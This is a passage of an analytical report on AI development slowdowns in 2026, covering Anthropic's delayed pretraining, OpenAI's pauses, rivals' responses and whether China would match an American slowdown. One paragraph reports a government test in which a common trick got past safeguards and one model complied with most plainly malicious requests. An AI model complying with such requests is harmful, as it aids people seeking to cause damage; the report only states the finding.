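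Other readers replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be foolish to risk its reputation for such a small gain. The prospectus is better evidence, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. For that reason Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic moved something. But Anthropic is the only source for the dates, and it alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start.

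The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of what the new model did during them.

Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. They could presumably check the training schedule to confirm that the run started late. This would be a small burden for Anthropic, and it would give OpenAI and Google better evidence than rumors, which misled OpenAI in 2022.

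### What holding back cost

OpenAI reported that its summer pause brought significant costs and delays to its research, and the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic lost part of its lead by restricting Mythos. Constantin also reports Amodei saying that competitors sometimes market their own models as having less strict biological safeguards than Anthropic's.

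There is no sign yet that the November delay has hurt Anthropic in the market. Its shares rose on the morning of the news, by about 7% according to Tech Trenches, or by 8% to $99 according to Financial Times figures cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Some of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier, so it had new products to sell. However, it has moved dozens of employees from building models to security and monitoring, which leaves fewer people to build them, and it may lose sales in 2027 if its next model is late.

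If investors don't punish a short delay, other companies can copy it more easily, but it is also a less convincing sign of how worried Anthropic is. OpenAI's pauses were shorter, but they stopped work already under way, and OpenAI says they hurt.

The table lists each episode in order, with the most likely answer to whether the restraint caused what rivals did.

| Episode | What the developer held back | What rivals did next | Did the restraint cause it? |
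| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full release, for nine months | Some groups also held back, but one published a copy after six months | Partly, in both cases |
| Claude, 2022–23 | Release, for at least six months, without announcing it | OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT | No, but rumors of the chatbot may have |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release, for about seven months | Anthropic and Google launched chatbots | No, they were answering ChatGPT |
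| Six-month letter, 2023 | Nothing | All major developers carried on | There was no restraint to copy |
| Mythos, 2026 | General release, for about four months | OpenAI nearly caught up by late May and later restricted Astra; Zhipu came close on hacking by October | Probably not |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training, for two weeks; its largest run for longer | Anthropic did not slow down | No visible effect |
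| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Nothing at first | Rival chiefs voiced support; OpenAI promised to admit evaluators | Very probably, for the evaluators |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1, 2026 | Training and evaluation of its best models | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | No, the release was already in preparation |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining, for at least six weeks | OpenAI proposed limits; no rival announced a matching delay | Too early to tell |

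## Whether China would follow an American slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei asked the United States both to pace its own AI companies and to hold China back by denying it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping distillation and protecting American models from theft. He predicted that these measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). He also proposed negotiating with China on four increasingly ambitious levels. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, they range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

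### How Beijing responded

Two days later, China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

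*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected mainly to the order of events, in which the United States would choke off Chinese AI and widen the gap before offering to negotiate. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open models.

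These responses reject Amodei's terms without denying that AI is dangerous. Global Times listed loss of control among the problems facing all of humanity. China Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But neither newspaper suggested that China would slow down if the United States did. Both publish for foreign readers and would attack chip controls whatever Beijing planned, so their tone is weak evidence of its intentions.

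Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave a fuller explanation in June, after Anthropic called for a joint pause. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), argues that governments treat rapid AI progress as a matter of national security, and that none is inclined to limit itself voluntarily. It adds that a company could say it had slowed down and carry on in private. The researchers note that eight American companies had just agreed to put their AI on the US military's classified networks, and that Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after calling for a pause. A Chinese official who shares these suspicions would probably doubt an American slowdown, much as Soviet officials doubted that Nixon had really given up biological weapons.

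### China's proposals and its own rules

China has its own plans for governing AI internationally. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Both emphasize giving developing countries access to AI, and neither limits how fast companies may advance. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have also spoken out against what it calls "new historical injustices" in AI. They would see a treaty that froze the current ranking of countries in AI as one of these injustices.

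China already delays some releases at home. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard requires each company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer. The search company Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August, once it had approval.

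These rules mostly cover political content, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a more capable model and use it for research without passing the assessment. But the regulator already knows the main developers and can hold back their products, so Beijing could probably impose a slowdown quickly if it wanted one.

The Chinese government may soon restrict releases abroad as well. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that officials have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to some of their best models. Such limits would keep Chinese technology from foreigners but wouldn't slow the companies' research.

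### What Chinese developers say and do

Several leading Chinese developers have said they want to do more than follow. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that China couldn't remain a follower forever, and that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. But in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

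Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing and security. But Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, reports in *2028* that only three of the 13 top ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the American government in which testers used a common trick to get around models' safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

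By early December, neither Anthropic's American rivals nor the leading Chinese developers had announced a matching delay. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download despite having promised at Seoul to keep risks within limits, though it may have judged the risk acceptable. Even so, the release suggests that Zhipu didn't feel obliged to match Anthropic's caution over Mythos.

### China as a deliberate fast follower

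Some analysts think China isn't trying very hard to reach the frontier first. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a strategy of putting cheap, reliable models to work in factories and consumer products, on the theory that these will pay off sooner than the most advanced models. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, such as over 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng recommends extending this strategy abroad by using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

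Beijing has also been willing to accept somewhat slower AI development to reduce its dependence on American chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If the government had thought a few months' delay in AI would be decisive, it would probably have let them buy it.

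The results of this strategy are unclear. CSIS found that surveys disagree about which country uses AI more. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 15% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26% in the United States. China does have more than five times as many factory robots as the United States.

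It's also hard to tell whether Chinese companies concentrate on applications by choice or because they don't have enough chips to compete at the frontier. If chips are the reason, an American pause that gave them a chance to take the lead could change their strategy.

### China as a rival that would use the pause

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. The best evidence that Beijing would exploit a pause is its fear of falling behind. Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese leaders believe losing ground in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise. The report also found that the rivalry was pushing leaders in both countries to set aside their concerns about dangerous AI.

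In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. This suggests that Beijing wouldn't slow down before it had caught up. It is less clear whether it would slow down after that, because a government can refuse to be second without needing to be far ahead.

Fear of falling behind gives China a motive to speed up, but its developers were already short of the chips they would need to do so. Chinese executives call this shortage their main constraint. Anthropic quotes one as saying that a supply of restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact.

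### China as a government that fears losing control

Chinese leaders have talked about losing control of AI more consistently than Trump has. At the September summit in Washington, Xi said both countries should make sure AI is "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China's standards agency and its internet regulator have also warned that AI could escape human control. The Communist Party has its own reason to worry, since it tries to control anything in China that could organize people or spread information.

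The two governments have reached some small agreements. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the September 2026 summit, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. When they met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but they didn't put this in writing, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.)

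None of this required China to train a model later than it had planned. It shows that Beijing is willing to discuss the risks, which is also consistent with the other two accounts of its strategy. China could want a slowdown simply because it is behind. After the summit, Trump said of the Chinese that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But just before it, he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, so his remarks are a poor guide to what China wants.

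A race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described by The New Indian Express, helps explain why China can fit such different accounts. The model varies four things: the gap between two rivals, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether there is anything to win. In some cases both rivals would rather pause, but each fears the other won't. In others the leader pauses and the follower sprints. The follower stops sprinting once it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, so a China that looks like an opportunist today could become a partner after a serious accident.

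### After six months

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow the leader so closely. It concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead considerably but probably not eliminate it.

Gan's simpler equation gives a rough idea of how much China's choices matter. Suppose China starts six months behind and gets 58% of its progress by copying, which fits a catch-up time of nine months. The table shows how far ahead the United States would be after six months, measured in months of American progress at full speed.

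| What China does | All American developers stop | All American developers halve their speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries on as before | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Doubles the speed of its own research | China is ahead by 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Slows as much as the United States | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If China puts applications first, it would carry on, and its companies might move people into product work as fewer new American ideas became available. If it is determined to win, it would try to double its research speed, which would let it catch up in about five and a half months if America had halted. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, doubling it takes four times as many chips. Chinese developers could divert some chips from serving customers, but they could hardly quadruple the number they use for research within six months.

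A Chinese government that feared losing control might slow down immediately, or it might wait until it had nearly caught up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. American officials could therefore spend most of the six months watching the gap shrink without learning whether China would slow down too.

Chinese budgets and rules would be better evidence than benchmark scores of how China was responding to an American slowdown. A rapid shift of chips into training would suggest that Beijing wanted to overtake the United States. If China's regulator extended its security assessments from public products to training, that would be strong evidence of reciprocity, because the change would burden Chinese companies.

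### What Washington wants

Trump has mostly treated slowing down as a way to lose. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Trump became somewhat more open to safety measures in the fall. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. In Shenzhen later that month, he said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching, but he opposed any global regulation that would stifle it.

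Trump's own figures imply that the United States has more room to slow down than he acknowledges. He said in September that it led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, American companies could stop for six months and still be at least six months ahead, even if China didn't slow at all. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the same pause would leave them almost level with China.

The US government can stop a company when it wants to. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, China Daily). The order restricted who could use the models and did not address how fast Anthropic built new ones. Wang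 and Zhang saw it as a Cold War tactic.

A federal law that slowed every American developer would solve much of the problem companies complain about. OpenAI couldn't overtake Anthropic during a delay that bound them both, and neither would need to trust the other or risk breaking antitrust law. But the law wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. The United States would then be in Anthropic's current position, that of a leader that has slowed down without knowing what its rival will do. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

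Customers could also turn to Chinese models during a long American delay. Graylin reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, were Chinese. According to ChinaTalk, American companies would lose some revenue in a slowdown, but that revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

### Using chip controls to buy time

Amodei and Anthropic want to lengthen the American lead so that the United States could give up some of it and still be ahead. Chip controls would slow China's own research, and better security would slow its copying. In the example above, halving China's computing power for research would slow that research by about 30% and increase the time China needed to catch up with a halted America from nine months to about eleven. The gain is modest because most of China's progress in the example comes from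 copying.

The gain would be larger if the controls had years to work before the slowdown, because the American lead could grow in that time. Amodei expects his measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. But if AI is improving itself as fast as he thinks, the United States may need to slow down long before those years are over.

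Critics doubt that the controls have worked. Graylin says the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening them. Most estimates of the current gap are larger, and nobody knows how close China would have come with all the chips it wanted. Anthropic replies that Chinese developers stayed close through distillation and by getting around the controls. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. But Chinese executives' complaints about the controls support Anthropic on whether they work, since the executives would have little reason to mind controls that didn't.

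A more serious objection is that the controls make Beijing less willing to slow down in return. Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). Chinese suspicion also predates the debate about pacing. Fudan University's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces the pressure on Chinese technology back to Trump's first term, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Someone in Beijing who remembers that could easily see safety as just the latest reason given for an old policy.

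Anthropic argues that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large lead. In a close race, it says, companies on both sides release models with less testing, and governments avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but a large lead could also make the US government less interested in a deal. Trump said he wouldn't share more with China because "we're leading by a lot".

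Salib would instead make the pressure conditional, with the United States using "the threat of throttling" to encourage China to agree to a mutual slowdown. This gives Beijing a reason to cooperate, but only if it believes the pressure would stop once it did. Amodei's stated aim of widening the lead for years makes that harder to believe. Washington has also weakened its bargaining position by licensing sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, to China. If it allows these sales without asking for restraint in return, it shortens the time it could gain from a slowdown and gives up something it could have traded.

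Chip controls work without Beijing's goodwill, so they suit a short American slowdown better than a long one, which would eventually need China's agreement. The KU Leuven model suggests that changing China's view of the danger would do more to secure that agreement than cutting its chip supply. The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. The new incident channel could be an easy way to change China's view, if American companies and officials are willing to show their Chinese counterparts what went wrong.
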